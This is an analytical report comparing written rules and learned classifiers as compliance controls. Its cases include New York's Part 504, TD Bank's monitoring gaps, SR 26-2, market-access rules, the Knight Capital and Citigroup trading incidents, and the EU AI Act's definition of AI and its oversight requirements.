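New York has required written scenarios since 2017. Part 504 of its Department of Financial Services rules applies to state-licensed banks, including branches of foreign banks, and to cheque cashers and money transmitters. Monitoring may be manual or automated, but each firm must have detection scenarios with thresholds that fit its own risks. It must document the scenarios, their assumptions and their parameters, and keep reviewing whether they are still relevant. Each year the board or a senior officer must certify compliance.

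Part 504 sets none of the amounts, unlike the output floor on bank capital, which sets a fixed percentage. It is close to the compromise that Coglianese and Crum's view allows, in which the law requires a readable control and the firm chooses the control's conditions. A firm can add a classifier, but if it ran only a classifier, it would probably have trouble showing that it had documented detection scenarios.

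The most useful requirement in Part 504 may be end-to-end testing, both before and after a firm puts a system into use. The tests must cover the logic of each scenario and the data that reach it, including how the firm codes its transactions and maps them from one system to another. An auditor can learn from reading a scenario how it treats a transaction, but not which transactions the software receives.

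### TD Bank's unmonitored transactions

TD Bank is the tenth-largest bank in the United States. The bank and its US parent company pleaded guilty in October 2024 and agreed to pay over $1.8 billion to settle the Justice Department's investigation, according to the IRS's *TD Bank pleads guilty to Bank Secrecy Act and money laundering conspiracy* (2024). FinCEN and other regulators imposed their own penalties.

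TD had about 40 written scenarios, but the U.S. Department of Justice found that its software did not monitor 14.6 billion transactions, worth $18.3 trillion, from January 2018 to April 2024. These were 92% of the bank's transactions by number and 74% by value. They included all domestic transfers through the automated clearing house (ACH), the network that carries wages, bills and some payment-app transfers, as well as most cheques and all transfers between accounts at TD. Much of this activity was low-risk, and the $18.3 trillion is not an estimate of laundering. The laundering networks that investigators identified moved about $670 million through the bank.

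The gap began with a choice about data in 2008, when the bank installed the software. Staff proposed a scenario for ACH transfers in 2012, but an executive rejected it. Others raised the gap in 2019 and 2020 without success. Senior managers expected each department's budget to stay flat from year to year. According to the Justice Department, the bank added no new scenarios between 2014 and late 2022 and removed at least nine.

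One of the scenarios it had switched off covered large cash deposits by businesses. The bank paused it in 2011, intending to recalibrate it, and left it off until late 2022. During that time, a group that claimed to trade in jewellery and precious metals deposited $122 million in cash in one account, which generated no alerts. The paused scenario would have generated about 161 alerts, and another 271 on accounts of a second network. Anyone with the old records can get such a count by rerunning a written scenario, or by rerunning a classifier if the bank has kept the exact version.

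Da Ying Sze, who ran that second network, did not need to structure his deposits. He sometimes deposited more than $1 million in cash in a day, and he gave branch staff gift cards worth over $57,000. The bank filed cash reports under its $10,000 rule, but 564 of them, covering $413 million, did not identify him as the person making the transaction. The form came pre-filled with the account holder's details, and employees often left them unchanged.

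The scenarios for risky countries also failed when their inputs were wrong. FinCEN found that in June 2023, about 7% of the bank's outgoing international wires listed "US" as the destination country, so a scenario that looked up the country would treat them as domestic. Bank staff thought the error might be ten years old, and an auditor could not have found it by reading the scenario.

An auditor could have found a fault in the bank's monitoring of Zelle, a service for payments between individuals, by reading the written scenarios. In 2020 the bank added Zelle payments to two scenarios written for wires, which required totals of about $9,000 or $10,000 within five days. Zelle limited a customer to $10,000 in any 30 days, so a customer would have had to use all or nearly all of that limit within five days to cause an alert. The bank expected fewer than ten alerts a month.

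Most threshold changes were in the direction of fewer alerts, as expected given the cost of reviewing them. When staff reviewed the scenarios for high-risk countries, managers approved only changes that would not increase false positives. Adding every country on the bank's own high-risk list to the scenarios for cash machine withdrawals would have increased monthly alerts by more than 250%.

Below-the-line testing is a standard way to look for suspicious activity that alerts miss. Analysts sample activity just under a threshold and review it as if it had generated alerts. If many of the cases deserve a suspicious activity report, the threshold is too high. TD's compliance officer described this test to an internal committee in 2018, when another bank had just got into trouble for abandoning it. TD itself had effectively stopped by then, and up to 2022 it tested only one of its scenarios this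 way. The test would catch the launderer who deposits $4,900 at a time, but not the one who uses five accounts, because the second launderer's deposits are not near any threshold the scenario applies.

### What examiners saw, and when

The Office of the Comptroller of the Currency (OCC), which supervises national banks, had warned TD about its monitoring for more than a decade. In 2013 it found that the bank needed a procedure for developing new scenarios. In 2015 it told the bank to monitor high-risk customers more closely. In 2017, 2018 and 2019, bank executives told OCC examiners that new scenarios for these customers were in development, but the bank never introduced them. In 2018 the OCC also criticised delays in the bank's technology projects. In 2020 the bank's own auditors found that it still had no formal procedure for developing new scenarios.

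These findings concerned how the bank maintained its scenarios. None of them shows that examiners knew how much activity the scenarios missed. FinCEN found that a 2017 internal assessment correctly recorded that the bank was not actively monitoring domestic ACH transfers. Later assessments listed ACH as covered because the software monitored the small international portion, and nobody traced transactions through the system to check. TD admitted the facts in its plea agreements but neither admitted nor denied the rest of FinCEN's order, including its findings about these assessments.

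The bank learned the size of the gap in 2023, when it compared its old software with a replacement. According to one presentation, the replacement would cover an additional $220 billion of transactions a month. Executives saw at least four such presentations between August 2023 and February 2024 and did not inform the bank's regulators. The bank began to reduce the risk only after a regulator had learned of the gap. FinCEN does not specify when or how the regulator learned of it. American Banker's *TD money-laundering scandal puts supervision back under the microscope* reports that Karen Petrou of the consultancy Federal Financial Analytics thinks examiners should have found the problems years earlier. The publication could not tell whether regulators had noticed them before 2023.

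Some of what the bank told examiners comes close to audit gaming. In July 2021 executives told the OCC that the bank had "scenario based monitoring" of Zelle. This was literally true, but the bank repeatedly cited those scenarios to the regulator without giving the parameters that made them useless. An examiner who had asked for the scenario's threshold and Zelle's monthly limit could have quickly found the problem by comparing them.

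TD Bank was a national bank, so Part 504 did not apply to it, but an exercise much like the data-mapping test that Part 504 requires exposed the gap in 2023. TD's examiners could learn little from the written scenarios alone. They also needed an inventory of every type of transaction, matched against what the software received. A classifier running on the same 8% of transactions would also have missed the other 92%, and an auditor who measured its accuracy on the transactions it received would have found nothing wrong.

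### Trials of machine learning

A scenario catches only patterns that someone thought to write down, which is the main reason for trying a learned classifier. In *Detecting money laundering transactions with machine learning* (2020), Martin Jullum of the Norwegian Computing Center and four colleagues trained one on data from DNB, Norway's largest bank. They used ordinary transactions, transactions that the bank's alert system had flagged but analysts had not reported, and cases reported to the authorities. The classifier used customers' backgrounds and earlier transactions to estimate the probability that a new transaction should be reported.

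The machine-learning model did better than the bank's existing approach on the researchers' measure of performance. The researchers also found that leaving flagged but unreported cases out of the training data, as developers commonly did, could make a classifier worse. Those cases resemble laundering closely enough to trigger an alert, so a model can learn distinctions from them that it can't learn from ordinary transactions.

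The study measured success against the bank's own reports. A report records an analyst's suspicion rather than a court's verdict, and laundering that nobody at the bank noticed counts as innocent in the data. A classifier trained on such data may rank cases much as a good analyst would and still miss the schemes that analysts miss. If it did flag one, the evaluation would count that as an error.

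Simulated data avoid this problem, because whoever generates the transactions knows which ones are criminal. In Project Aurora (2023), the Bank for International Settlements (BIS), an organisation owned by central banks, compared written rules inside separate banks with machine learning and network analysis on data combined across banks and countries. The combined approach found up to three times as many laundering schemes and reduced false positives by up to 80%. However, the comparison changed both the detection method and the data. Some of the improvement must have come from having data on more of each scheme, and written rules might also have improved if they had run on the combined data.

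A more recent BIS experiment with the Bank of England, Project Hertha (2025), suggests smaller gains from looking beyond a single bank. It simulated 1.8 million accounts and 308 million transactions to test whether analysis across a whole payment system could add to what banks find individually. Participants found 12% more illicit accounts when they used the system-wide analysis, and the improvement was 26% for unfamiliar patterns of crime. Hertha did not compare a classifier with written scenarios either. Both projects also relied on simulated criminals, who behave as the designers imagined and adapt to a new control only if programmed to.

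A classifier that scores only the alerts the scenarios generate can save analysts' time but can't find anything the scenarios missed. If analysts in the earlier example review only the highest-scoring 30% of the 10,089 alerts, and these include 86 of the 90 correct ones, their workload falls by 70% and coverage falls from 90% to 86%.

If the classifier scores every account instead, it may find some of the ten launderers that the scenarios missed, but it will also produce false alerts of its own. The bank's analysts then have to investigate cases that match no written pattern, and they may struggle to explain in a report what was suspicious. A bank that replaced its scenarios altogether could no longer state in advance that, for example, two $9,000 cash deposits in a week will always generate an alert.

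### Which controls count as models

US bank regulators have long expected banks to validate their models, which means assessing whether a model performs as intended and where its limits are. In April 2026 the Federal Reserve, the OCC and the Federal Deposit Insurance Corporation replaced their 2011 guidance on the subject, SR 11-7, with SR 26-2, the Federal Reserve's *Revised Guidance on Model Risk Management* (2026). They also withdrew SR 21-8, a 2021 statement on how the 2011 guidance applied to anti-money-laundering systems.

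SR 11-7 defined a model as a quantitative method that applies statistical, economic, financial or mathematical theories, techniques and assumptions to turn data into quantitative estimates. SR 26-2 requires the method to be "complex" and removes mathematical theories from the list. It also excludes simple arithmetic and deterministic rule-based processes, unless statistical, economic or financial theories underpin "their design or use". A footnote excludes generative AI, which produces text or other content, and agentic AI, which carries out tasks on its own, because both are new and changing fast. Other kinds of AI remain covered.

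A classifier like the Norwegian one is clearly a model, while a program that adds up a customer's cash for the day and compares the total with $10,000 clearly is not. Sullivan & Cromwell's *Federal Banking Agencies Issue Revised Guidance on Model Risk Management* (2026) points out that such a program was not a model under the 2021 statement either. That statement also exempted simple tools that flag transactions on a single factor.

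Most scenarios are harder to classify. Suppose a bank sets the lower limit in its structuring scenario by studying past deposits from small businesses and choosing an amount that only 3% of them exceed. The running scenario still only compares and adds, but its design relies on statistics, so the exclusion for rule-based processes does not seem to apply. However, the definition also requires a complex method that produces estimates. The scenario is not very complex, and an alert is a yes or a no, so a bank's lawyers could argue either way.

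It may be more sensible to treat the scenario as a rule and the analysis that produced its threshold as a model. The analysis turns data into an estimate, and the statistical mistakes happen there. An auditor can read the $5,000 limit but needs a statistical test to tell whether it is a good one. TD Bank's history supports this distinction. FinCEN recounts that a model validation in 2015 found the bank's methods for adjusting thresholds statistically inadequate, and that another in 2017 recommended attention to catching real cases as well as avoiding false ones. A bank that classed its scenarios as plain rules, thresholds included, could cite the exclusion to skip such checks.

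Under the footnote on AI, the guidance covers a conventional classifier that reads alerts and closes the ones that look innocent, but not a language model that does the same job, even though the language model is harder to examine. The Federal Reserve tells banks to choose suitable controls for such systems through their general risk management. The OCC's *Model Risk Management* (2026) says the agencies plan to ask for information about banks' use of AI, including these systems. Legislators who define AI face the same problem of how to classify written rules, as the EU AI Act shows.

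SR 26-2 is not binding. The agencies expect it to be relevant mainly to banks with more than $30 billion in assets. Examiners will not criticise a bank merely for departing from it, although they can still act against unsafe practices or breaches of the law. The guidance also drops the earlier expectation that banks review each model at least once a year. An examiner who wants to see a validation of a bank's scenarios therefore has less guidance to cite than in 2025.

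### FinCEN's proposal to judge effectiveness

In April 2026, FinCEN proposed a more general change to what examiners look for, aiming to reward effectiveness over technical compliance. The proposed rule would require a bank to establish a programme against money laundering and then maintain it. FinCEN's *Fact Sheet* (2026) explains that establishing a programme means designing it around the bank's risks and keeping it current as they change, while maintaining it means carrying it out. Once a bank has established its programme, FinCEN would generally take enforcement action only over a significant or systemic failure to maintain it.

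The rule was still not final in early December 2026. Morrison Foerster reports that comments closed in June and that the Federal Reserve proposed matching requirements in July for the banks it supervises. In September, American Banker's event page *FinCEN's AML overhaul* (2026) still offered banks advice on preparing for a final rule. On 3 December, Appel (2026) reported in *Weak US AML rules leave financial system vulnerable to criminals* that the Financial Action Task Force, which sets international standards in this field, and two other bodies had concluded that the US was falling short against money laundering.

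The proposal would probably not have protected TD Bank. A programme that leaves out 92% of transactions and ignores new products for years has not kept up with the bank's risks, so FinCEN could treat it as badly designed. Even if FinCEN treated the problem as a failure to maintain the programme instead, that failure was systemic.

It is less clear whether an auditor would have found the gap sooner. Under the proposal, auditors would test a programme against objective criteria and the bank's own risk assessment, without substituting their judgement for the bank's. TD rated ACH products as medium risk from 2018 without documenting why, according to FinCEN, and later told a regulator that it had historically considered ACH payments low-risk. An auditor who felt bound by such ratings might accept the lack of monitoring. But auditors can check which transactions reach the software without judging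 risk, and the proposal would allow this.

A programme's effectiveness is also hard to measure. A bank can show that its reports helped the police, which is a better measure than the number it filed, but it can't show what share of the laundering it caught. A bank that files a few excellent reports and misses most of the laundering could therefore look more effective than one that catches twice as much but also files many poor reports.

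When deciding whether to act against a bank, FinCEN's director would also consider whether the bank uses innovative tools, such as AI, that show its anti-money-laundering programme is effective. FinCEN shares the industry's doubts about applying model-risk principles to these programmes. A language model that closes alerts could therefore count in a bank's favour with FinCEN, even though the other agencies' guidance on validating models would not cover it.

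## Automated trading: hard limits on every order

Money-laundering alerts usually come after the payment has gone through, but a trading program can send thousands of orders before anyone reads an alert. US and European law therefore requires brokers to check orders before they reach an exchange and reject those that exceed preset limits. These limits are hard blocks, which stop an action outright, unlike warnings that a person can override. They apply equally whether people wrote the program's instructions or trained it on data.

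### The US market access rule

By 2010 some US brokers were letting customers such as hedge funds send orders to exchanges under the broker's identifier without any filter. The Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) ended the practice that November by adopting Rule 15c3-5, the market access rule. The SEC's *Risk Management Controls for Brokers or Dealers With Market Access* (2010), which explains the rule, gives the example of an unfiltered program that malfunctions and sends 1,000 orders a second, each for 300 shares at $20. In two minutes it would send $720 million of orders.

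The Code of Federal Regulations (2011) requires a broker to set total credit or capital limits for each customer and for itself, and to reject orders that would exceed them. The broker must also reject orders that fall outside set price or size limits or appear to be duplicates.

Suppose a customer with a $1 million limit has $900,000 of orders waiting at exchanges. If the customer sends another for $200,000, the broker's system has to reject it, even if none of the earlier orders has led to a trade. Splitting the new order would get at most $100,000 of it through, because the limit applies to the total. The customer could still send some orders through a second broker.

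Because some strategies place many orders that never trade, the SEC lets a broker count waiting orders at a discount if a risk model supports it. If the model predicts that one in ten will trade, the $900,000 in waiting orders counts as $90,000 and the new order goes through. The fixed limit then depends on the firm's own estimate, as it does under the EU's temporary clause on the output floor. But a broker can compare predicted trades with actual ones every day, while a bank may wait years to learn that its default estimates were too low.

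Each broker, not the SEC, sets the amounts of its limits, based on what it knows about the customer, and documents the decision. An examiner can easily confirm that a limit works, but deciding whether it should be $1 million or $10 million takes judgement.

The rule also requires the limits to be under the broker's "direct and exclusive control", because a customer who could adjust them would be policing itself. The broker may buy the software from a supplier that is independent of the customer, but only the broker's staff may adjust the limits. The broker must keep a written description of its controls and review their effectiveness at least once a year, and its chief executive must certify each year that they comply with the rule. According to *Market Access Rule*, a guide from FINRA, the brokers' self-regulatory body, periodic tests of the controls are the basis for this certification.

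### The EU's list of controls

The EU's equivalent is the European Commission's *Commission Delegated Regulation (EU) 2017/589* (2017), known as RTS 6, a technical standard under the EU's main law on financial markets, MiFID II. It names specific controls, whereas the SEC describes what a broker's controls must prevent. A firm must have price collars, which block orders outside a set price range, a maximum value and a maximum volume for each order, and a cap on the number of messages it sends to an exchange. It must also count how often a trading strategy has run and disable it after a preset number of runs, until a designated employee turns it back on. The firm sets the amounts, as it does under the SEC's rule.

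Under RTS 6, a firm can send an order that its controls have blocked only for a specific trade and in exceptional circumstances. Before the order is sent, the risk management function must verify it and a designated person must authorise it, so the trader can't release it alone.

RTS 6 also requires a kill function that lets the firm immediately cancel any or all of its unexecuted orders. The European Securities and Markets Authority (ESMA) explained in a published answer on the standard that a single decision by the firm should be enough to do this. Rule 15c3-5 does not mention a kill function. Cancelling orders doesn't reverse completed trades, so any trades made before someone decides to use the function still stand.

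### Knight Capital, August 2012

Knight Capital handled about a tenth of all trading in US-listed shares. The program that failed there was a router that split customers' orders into smaller ones and sent them to exchanges. It was ordinary code, with no machine learning. The SEC's *In the Matter of Knight Capital Americas LLC* (2013) recounts that in late July 2012 a technician installed new code on seven of the router's eight servers but missed the eighth. The new code reused a software flag that had once activated Power Peg, a function that Knight had stopped using in 2003 but never deleted. Power Peg needed a counter to detect when a customer's order was complete, and Knight had moved that counter in 2005 without retesting the function.

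On 1 August, orders carrying the flag reached the eighth server and activated Power Peg, which kept sending orders to the market long after it had bought or sold what the customers wanted. In about 45 minutes, 212 customer orders led to 4 million trades. Knight ended up with unwanted holdings of about $3.5 billion in some stocks and short positions of about $3.15 billion in others, and lost more than $460 million on them.

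The SEC matched each missing control to a paragraph of the rule. Under the paragraph on erroneous and duplicate orders, it found that Knight had no adequate control on the router's output, such as a comparison of orders leaving the router with those entering it. Under the paragraph on capital limits, it found that the trades had accumulated in an internal account with a $2 million limit that Knight had not connected to the system sending the orders. At the average pace of those 45 minutes, the positions would have passed $2 million in about a second.

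Before the market opened, an internal system sent Knight staff 97 emails that mentioned the error "Power Peg disabled", but Knight had not designed them as alerts and staff generally did not read them. At the opening, senior staff saw the positions growing on a monitoring screen. The screen did not display the limits, lagged during heavy trading and could not stop orders. Technicians then tried to fix the problem by removing the new code from the seven working servers, but this activated Power Peg on those servers too.

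Knight had concluded a year earlier that it complied with the rule. Its review mostly listed existing controls and confirmed that they worked, without considering what would happen if the router malfunctioned. An auditor who tested every control on the list could have passed them all. In the PCAOB's terms, the main deficiency was in design rather than operation. The chief executive's certificate was also defective. The chief executive had not noticed a drafting error and certified only that Knight had "processes" to comply. Correcting the wording would not have improved the controls. Knight settled without admitting or denying the findings and paid $12 million in what the SEC (2013) described as its first enforcement action under the rule.

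### Citigroup, May 2022

On 2 May 2022, a trader at Citigroup's London broker-dealer wanted to sell a $58 million basket of European shares to hedge a client's trade. The order form had separate fields for the basket's value and the number of index units, and the trader typed 58 million into the units field. Each unit was worth about $7,684, so the system created a basket of 349 orders worth $444 billion.

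The trader checked the total in a field that should have shown the number of units multiplied by the index price. Because a data feed was down, the software used −1 as the price, and the field showed −58,000,000. This looked right to the trader, who expected to sell $58 million. Other fields showed the correct total, but the trader did not check them.

The Financial Conduct Authority (FCA), which regulates the conduct of UK financial firms, traced what happened to the basket. The figures in the table come from its *Final Notice* (2024).

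| Stage | Orders | Value |
|---|---:|---:|
| Trader enters the basket | 349 | $444 billion |
| Hard blocks stop individual orders | 58 | $248 billion |
| Remaining orders go to the execution system | 291 | $196 billion |
| Execution system does not accept orders | 7 | $7 billion |
| Controls suspend orders after selling begins | 242 | $163 billion |
| Orders remain available to trade | 42 | $24.6 billion |

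The execution system was spreading the sales over the day, so it had sold only $1.4 billion of shares when the trader cancelled the basket 14 minutes after entering it. A broad index of European shares fell just over 4% within five minutes of the first sales. Citigroup lost $48 million.

The hard blocks that worked applied to individual orders above $2 billion or 200 million shares. The average order in the mistaken basket was worth about $1.3 billion, so most passed. The average order in the basket the trader intended would have been worth about $166,000.

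The London desk had no hard block on the total value of a basket. Citigroup's equivalent desk in New York had had one since 2013, and in May 2022 its limit was $4 billion. The London basket was worth $444 billion, so the FCA could state without statistical analysis that the same control would have cancelled all of it. The FCA also found that a hard block on orders above 95% of a stock's average daily volume covered orders sent directly to the market, but not those sent through the execution system's algorithms. Citigroup added both missing blocks on 13 May.

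If a classifier had wrongly passed the basket, investigators could not have learned by rerunning it what to change to stop the next mistaken basket without blocking genuine ones.

The Prudential Regulation Authority's *Final Notice* (2024), from the UK regulator responsible for the firm's financial soundness, recounts repeated warnings about Citigroup's preventive controls between 2018 and 2022. None of those warnings mentioned the missing hard block on basket size. Such a block would not stop every harmful mistake, because a firm has to set it high enough to allow its largest legitimate trades, and it can only stop errors bigger than those. A basket of $3.9 billion, 67 times what the trader intended, would pass.

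### Why the warnings failed

Citigroup's order system showed the trader a pop-up with 711 messages, of which 18 were visible without scrolling. Hard blocks accounted for 65 of the messages, and the rest were warnings that the trader could override. The trader overrode all the warnings with one click, without scrolling through the list. The warning about the basket's total value was at the bottom and reported only that the total was unavailable because market data were missing. A final box then correctly displayed a total of about $196 billion, and the trader clicked "OK".

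False warnings probably contributed, because people who see many of them learn to click through without stopping to think. In November 2020 a trader on the same desk had dismissed a pop-up that turned out to matter, and explained that such pop-ups were frequent because of problems with data and price limits. Earlier that year internal auditors had found that nobody was monitoring whether traders' overrides were appropriate.

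The staff who monitored trading did not stop the basket either. The execution system generated 284 alerts about unusually large orders, but the team that normally watched for them was on leave and its stand-in did not escalate them. A second team's software filtered out 226 of 234 alerts about suspended orders, and that team emailed about the problem 20 minutes after the trader cancelled the basket.

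Written limits can also weaken over time. One Citigroup control suspended an order if the share price moved by 5%. The firm raised the threshold to 15% in March 2020, when the pandemic made markets volatile, and did not review it until after the incident. On another system, traders changed the maximum trade size about 985 times in 14 months without the required approval, although only 31 of the changes were increases. In January 2021 a software bug turned off a control against duplicate orders. Nobody at Citigroup noticed until May, when an exchange detected a stream of about 600 orders a second. The firm had generated more than a million orders before it stopped them.

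An external review in 2022 found that Citigroup's written inventory of controls gave the wrong threshold for one control and omitted others, so auditors also have to read the settings in the running system. The Prudential Regulation Authority criticised Citigroup for testing each system separately rather than end to end.

### Market manipulation

Size and price limits cannot detect market manipulation. Suppose a fund manager's bonus depends on a stock's closing price, and the manager buys 5,000 shares at $20 in the last minute of trading to push the price up. The order is worth $100,000 and is close to the market price, so it passes every limit. An honest index fund might send an identical order. The two orders differ only in purpose, which an investigator would have to infer from a pattern, such as similar purchases at the end of every quarter.

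RTS 6 requires a separate surveillance system that monitors all of a firm's orders and trades for signs of manipulation. It does not specify whether the system should use written scenarios or a learned classifier. The firm must review the system at least once a year, including how well it minimises false positives and false negatives. The system must be able to produce alerts by the start of the next trading day, or by the end of that day if people do part of the work. In the US, the SEC also does not require surveillance for manipulation to happen immediately. It lets a broker assign this surveillance by contract to another broker that knows the customer better, but does not let a broker hand over its credit and size limits in the same way.

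The European Commission writes in a recital to RTS 6 that "different types of risks should be addressed by different types of controls." A firm can fail at any of these controls. The FCA fined the same Citigroup company £12.6 million in 2022 for gaps in its surveillance for market abuse, and £27.8 million in 2024 over the mistaken basket. The Prudential Regulation Authority fined it another £33.9 million over the basket.

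### Machine learning in trading

The most detailed recent guidance on machine learning in trading is ESMA's non-binding *Supervisory Briefing on Algorithmic Trading in the EU* (February 2026). In 2024, ESMA and national regulators reviewed firms' pre-trade controls in response to a 2022 flash crash in the Nordic countries, almost certainly the Citigroup incident. The briefing reports that most firms had such controls, but that their practices differed and were not always robust.

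Under the briefing, a firm engages in algorithmic trading if a computer determines any parameter of an order, such as its timing, price or quantity, even if a person approves the order before it is sent. Machine-learning strategies count if they influence these decisions, even if they don't send the orders themselves. By the same reasoning, RTS 6 would cover an AI agent that decides how many shares to buy. The maximum order value would apply to the agent's orders as it does to a human trader's. This limit is a simple example of the permission rules that developers write for AI agents.

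ESMA regards retraining a machine-learning component as a reason to consider retesting the strategy. It also warns that small recalibrations can add up to a material change that nobody has tested. A fixed limit on order value stays the same when the firm retrains the model, but the firm may need to reconsider the limit if the new version trades more often or in larger amounts.

According to the law firm CMS's *ESMA Supervisory Briefing on Algorithmic Trading in the EU*, ESMA treats hard blocks as mandatory and strongly recommends warnings. It also expects firms that use AI to cover how AI affects trading decisions in their annual self-assessments, and says trading algorithms should be explainable, though CMS notes that many AI tools may not be. A hard block can still limit the orders of a program that nobody can explain, but it doesn't show whether an order within the limits is a sensible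 trade or part of a manipulation.

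## The EU AI Act: what counts as AI and what a conformity assessment inspects

EU law lists the hard limits a trading firm must place on its orders. The EU's AI Act, in force since August 2024, covers many more kinds of system and is much less specific. It bans some uses of AI and classes others, such as deciding who is eligible for public benefits, as high-risk. The provider of a high-risk system, usually the company that developed it, must meet requirements on risk management, documentation, human oversight and robustness. Before selling the system or putting it into service, the provider must show that the system meets these requirements, through a procedure called a conformity assessment.

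The Act's requirements for high-risk systems apply only to AI, so a written rule that works on its own usually falls outside them.

### What counts as AI

Article 3(1) defines an AI system as a machine-based system that operates with some autonomy and "infers, from the input it receives, how to generate outputs" such as predictions, recommendations or decisions. A system can meet this definition whether or not it keeps learning after release. The article does not define inference. Recital 12, which explains the law but imposes no duties, excludes systems based on "rules defined solely by natural persons to automatically execute operations". But it also names two kinds of technique that enable inference: machine learning, and logic- and knowledge-based approaches that work from knowledge people have encoded. An expert system consists largely of rules written by specialists, so the recital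 seems both to exclude and include it, as the legal blog Data Protection Report pointed out.

The European Commission used examples to try to distinguish AI systems from other software in its *Commission Guidelines on the definition of an artificial intelligence system* (2025). The guidelines are not binding, and only the EU's Court of Justice can settle what the Act means.

| System | AI? | The Commission's reason |
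|---|---|---|
| Fraud detector trained on labelled transactions | Yes | It learns from data |
| Early expert system for medical diagnosis | Yes | It draws conclusions from doctors' encoded knowledge |
| Database query for customers who bought a product last month | No | It follows fixed instructions |
| Chess program that scores positions by a written formula | No | It applies a classical heuristic |
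| Forecast that always predicts the historical average price | No | A basic statistical rule can do the same |

By these examples, a classifier that a bank trained on past deposits is AI, but a program that flags every cash deposit above $10,000 is not, because it does much the same thing as the database query. TD Bank's scenarios would probably not count as AI either, because each compared transactions with fixed amounts.

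A bank could also write rules that build on one another. One rule might rate a customer's trade as cash-intensive, a second might combine that rating with the customer's country, and a third might use the result to determine whether to generate an alert. The Commission lists chaining among the operations of logic-based AI systems, so this set of rules might well count as AI, even though people wrote every rule and the same input always gives the same result.

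No clear principle connects the examples. The Commission also lists sorting and searching among the operations of logic-based AI, yet it excludes databases that sort and chess programs that search. It refers to certain "non-AI medical device expert systems" without explaining how they differ from the medical expert systems it counts as AI. Data Protection Report concluded that the definition seems to exclude basic rules and include complex ones, regardless of who wrote them, with no clear line between the two. US bank regulators created similar uncertainty when they limited "model" to complex methods in SR 26-2.

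In *AI system definition guidelines fail to provide clarity* (2025), the Irish Council for Civil Liberties, a campaign group, objected to some of the Commission's reasons for excluding systems from the definition of AI. The Commission treats long-established use as a sign that a method is only basic data processing. It also excludes some machine-learning systems because a basic statistical rule could perform as well. The council considers the age of a method irrelevant. Data Protection Report suggests, as a possible defence, that the Act may be aimed at new technologies whose risks people don't yet fully understand. That would be a reasonable policy, but Article 3(1) doesn't mention a method's age.

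The two also disagree about a sentence that excludes systems for improving or speeding up established optimisation methods, "such as linear or logistic regression methods". Data Protection Report says this could exempt the regressions that lenders and insurers use to score customers. The council thinks the sentence excludes regression only when it is used to aid optimisation, so a regression that helps decide who gets public benefits is still AI. The council's reading seems better, because the Commission explains the exclusion by contrasting faster computation with changes to a system's decisions. The Commission also counts fraud detectors trained on labelled data as AI and makes no exception for those that use regression.

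The law firm Orrick was more positive in *EU Commission Clarifies Definition of AI Systems* (2025), calling the guidelines a useful tool for companies. All three commented on the version the Commission published in February 2025. The final version, from July 2025, still contains the sentences the council criticised.

The Act's definition of AI depends heavily on how a system was built, whereas an auditor's work depends more on the system's form. CORELS used court data to derive a short list of conditions for predicting arrest, so a program that applies the list is probably AI, unless the exclusion for simple predictions covers it. If a criminologist had written the same conditions from experience, the program would probably not be AI, although an auditor could read and test it in the same way.

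### A rule on its own and a rule inside a high-risk system

Suppose a manufacturer makes an insulin pump that calculates each dose with a conventional formula and has a written rule that limits delivery to 10 units an hour. The pump contains no AI, so the AI Act's requirements do not apply to it, although the law on medical devices does.

Now suppose the manufacturer replaces the cap with a trained model that recognises and blocks dangerous doses. The European Parliament and Council's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), which amended the Act that July, defines a safety component as one meant to prevent or reduce risks to health, safety or property, or whose failure would endanger them. The trained model meets this definition. An AI system that is a safety component of a medical device is high-risk if the device needs an outside assessment, as an insulin pump does. The trained model therefore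 brings the pump under the Act's high-risk requirements, while a written cap with the same purpose would not.

This gives manufacturers a reason to prefer written rules, which is helpful if the rule works about as well as a trained detector. But it could also lead a manufacturer to leave out a detector that would catch more. A cap has to allow the largest dose that any patient needs, so it would pass 8 units for a patient who needs none. A detector that also reads the patient's blood sugar might block that dose.

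If a learned model calculates the doses and the manufacturer adds a written cap, the model is high-risk because its failure would endanger the patient. The cap itself is still not an AI system, but it is one of the manufacturer's controls on the model's risks, so the manufacturer has to document and test it too.

The exclusion of written rules can also leave harmful systems unassessed. If an agency decides on benefits with a simple formula that people wrote, a mistake in the formula could wrongly refuse thousands of applicants. An auditor who read the formula might find the mistake quickly, but the Act would not require a conformity assessment or any other review of it.

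The Act also has lighter data requirements for AI systems built without training a model, such as expert systems. For these systems, its data quality criteria apply only to the testing data sets.

### Does the Act require a deterministic control?

Article 9 requires a provider first to eliminate or reduce risks through the system's design, as far as is technically feasible. Where appropriate, the provider must then add controls for the risks it can't eliminate. It must also give the organisations that use the system the information they need and, where appropriate, training. The remaining risk must be acceptable.

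The article does not mention written rules, but it could lead a manufacturer to add one. If the pump's manufacturer relied on a learned model and a warning in the manual, an assessor could point out that a cap on doses is technically feasible and would rule out the largest overdoses. The manufacturer would struggle to explain why it had left the cap out. This argument works because a dose is a quantity that a rule can limit. No equally simple cap exists for a system that ranks job applicants unfairly.

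Article 9 also requires testing against "prior defined metrics and probabilistic thresholds" that suit the system's purpose. The provider chooses them. If the pump's manufacturer decided to accept no more than one dangerous dose in 10,000, then by the rule of three it would need about 30,000 random tests without a failure to show with 95% confidence that it had met that threshold. The cap would need only a handful of tests around its limit, but an assessor would still have to check that the pump correctly measures how much insulin it has delivered in the past hour.

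Article 14, on human oversight, requires providers to design high-risk systems so that the people overseeing them can, as appropriate and proportionate, disregard or reverse a system's output and stop it with a button or a similar procedure that leaves it in a safe state. The stop function is probably the closest the Act comes to requiring a deterministic control, because pressing the button should always have the same effect. But it depends on someone deciding to press it. Knight Capital's staff watched unwanted positions grow without finding a way to stop them, and the pump's owner may be asleep when the pump needs to be stopped.

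The article has a stricter rule for systems that identify people remotely from biometric data such as their faces. An organisation using one may not act on an identification until at least two competent people have separately confirmed it. EU or national law can waive this in policing, migration, border control and asylum. An auditor can count the confirmations in a log but cannot tell from it whether the second person looked carefully or clicked through, as Citigroup's trader did with 711 messages. *How to Test for Compliance with Human Oversight Requirements in AI Regulation?* (2025) argues more generally that traditional compliance tests, which work for documentation or accuracy, cannot easily establish whether human oversight is effective.

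Under Article 15, a high-risk system must be accurate, robust and secure to an appropriate level, and its instructions must state how accurate it is. The system must also resist outsiders' attempts to exploit its weaknesses, including, where appropriate, inputs designed to make the model err. The article lists backup and fail-safe plans only as measures that a provider's technical solutions "may include". Recital 75 gives the example of a mechanism that safely interrupts a system when it operates outside predetermined boundaries. Nolte, Rateike and Finck (2025), in *Robustness and Cybersecurity in the EU Artificial Intelligence Act*, identify legal shortcomings in these provisions and the matching ones for general-purpose models.

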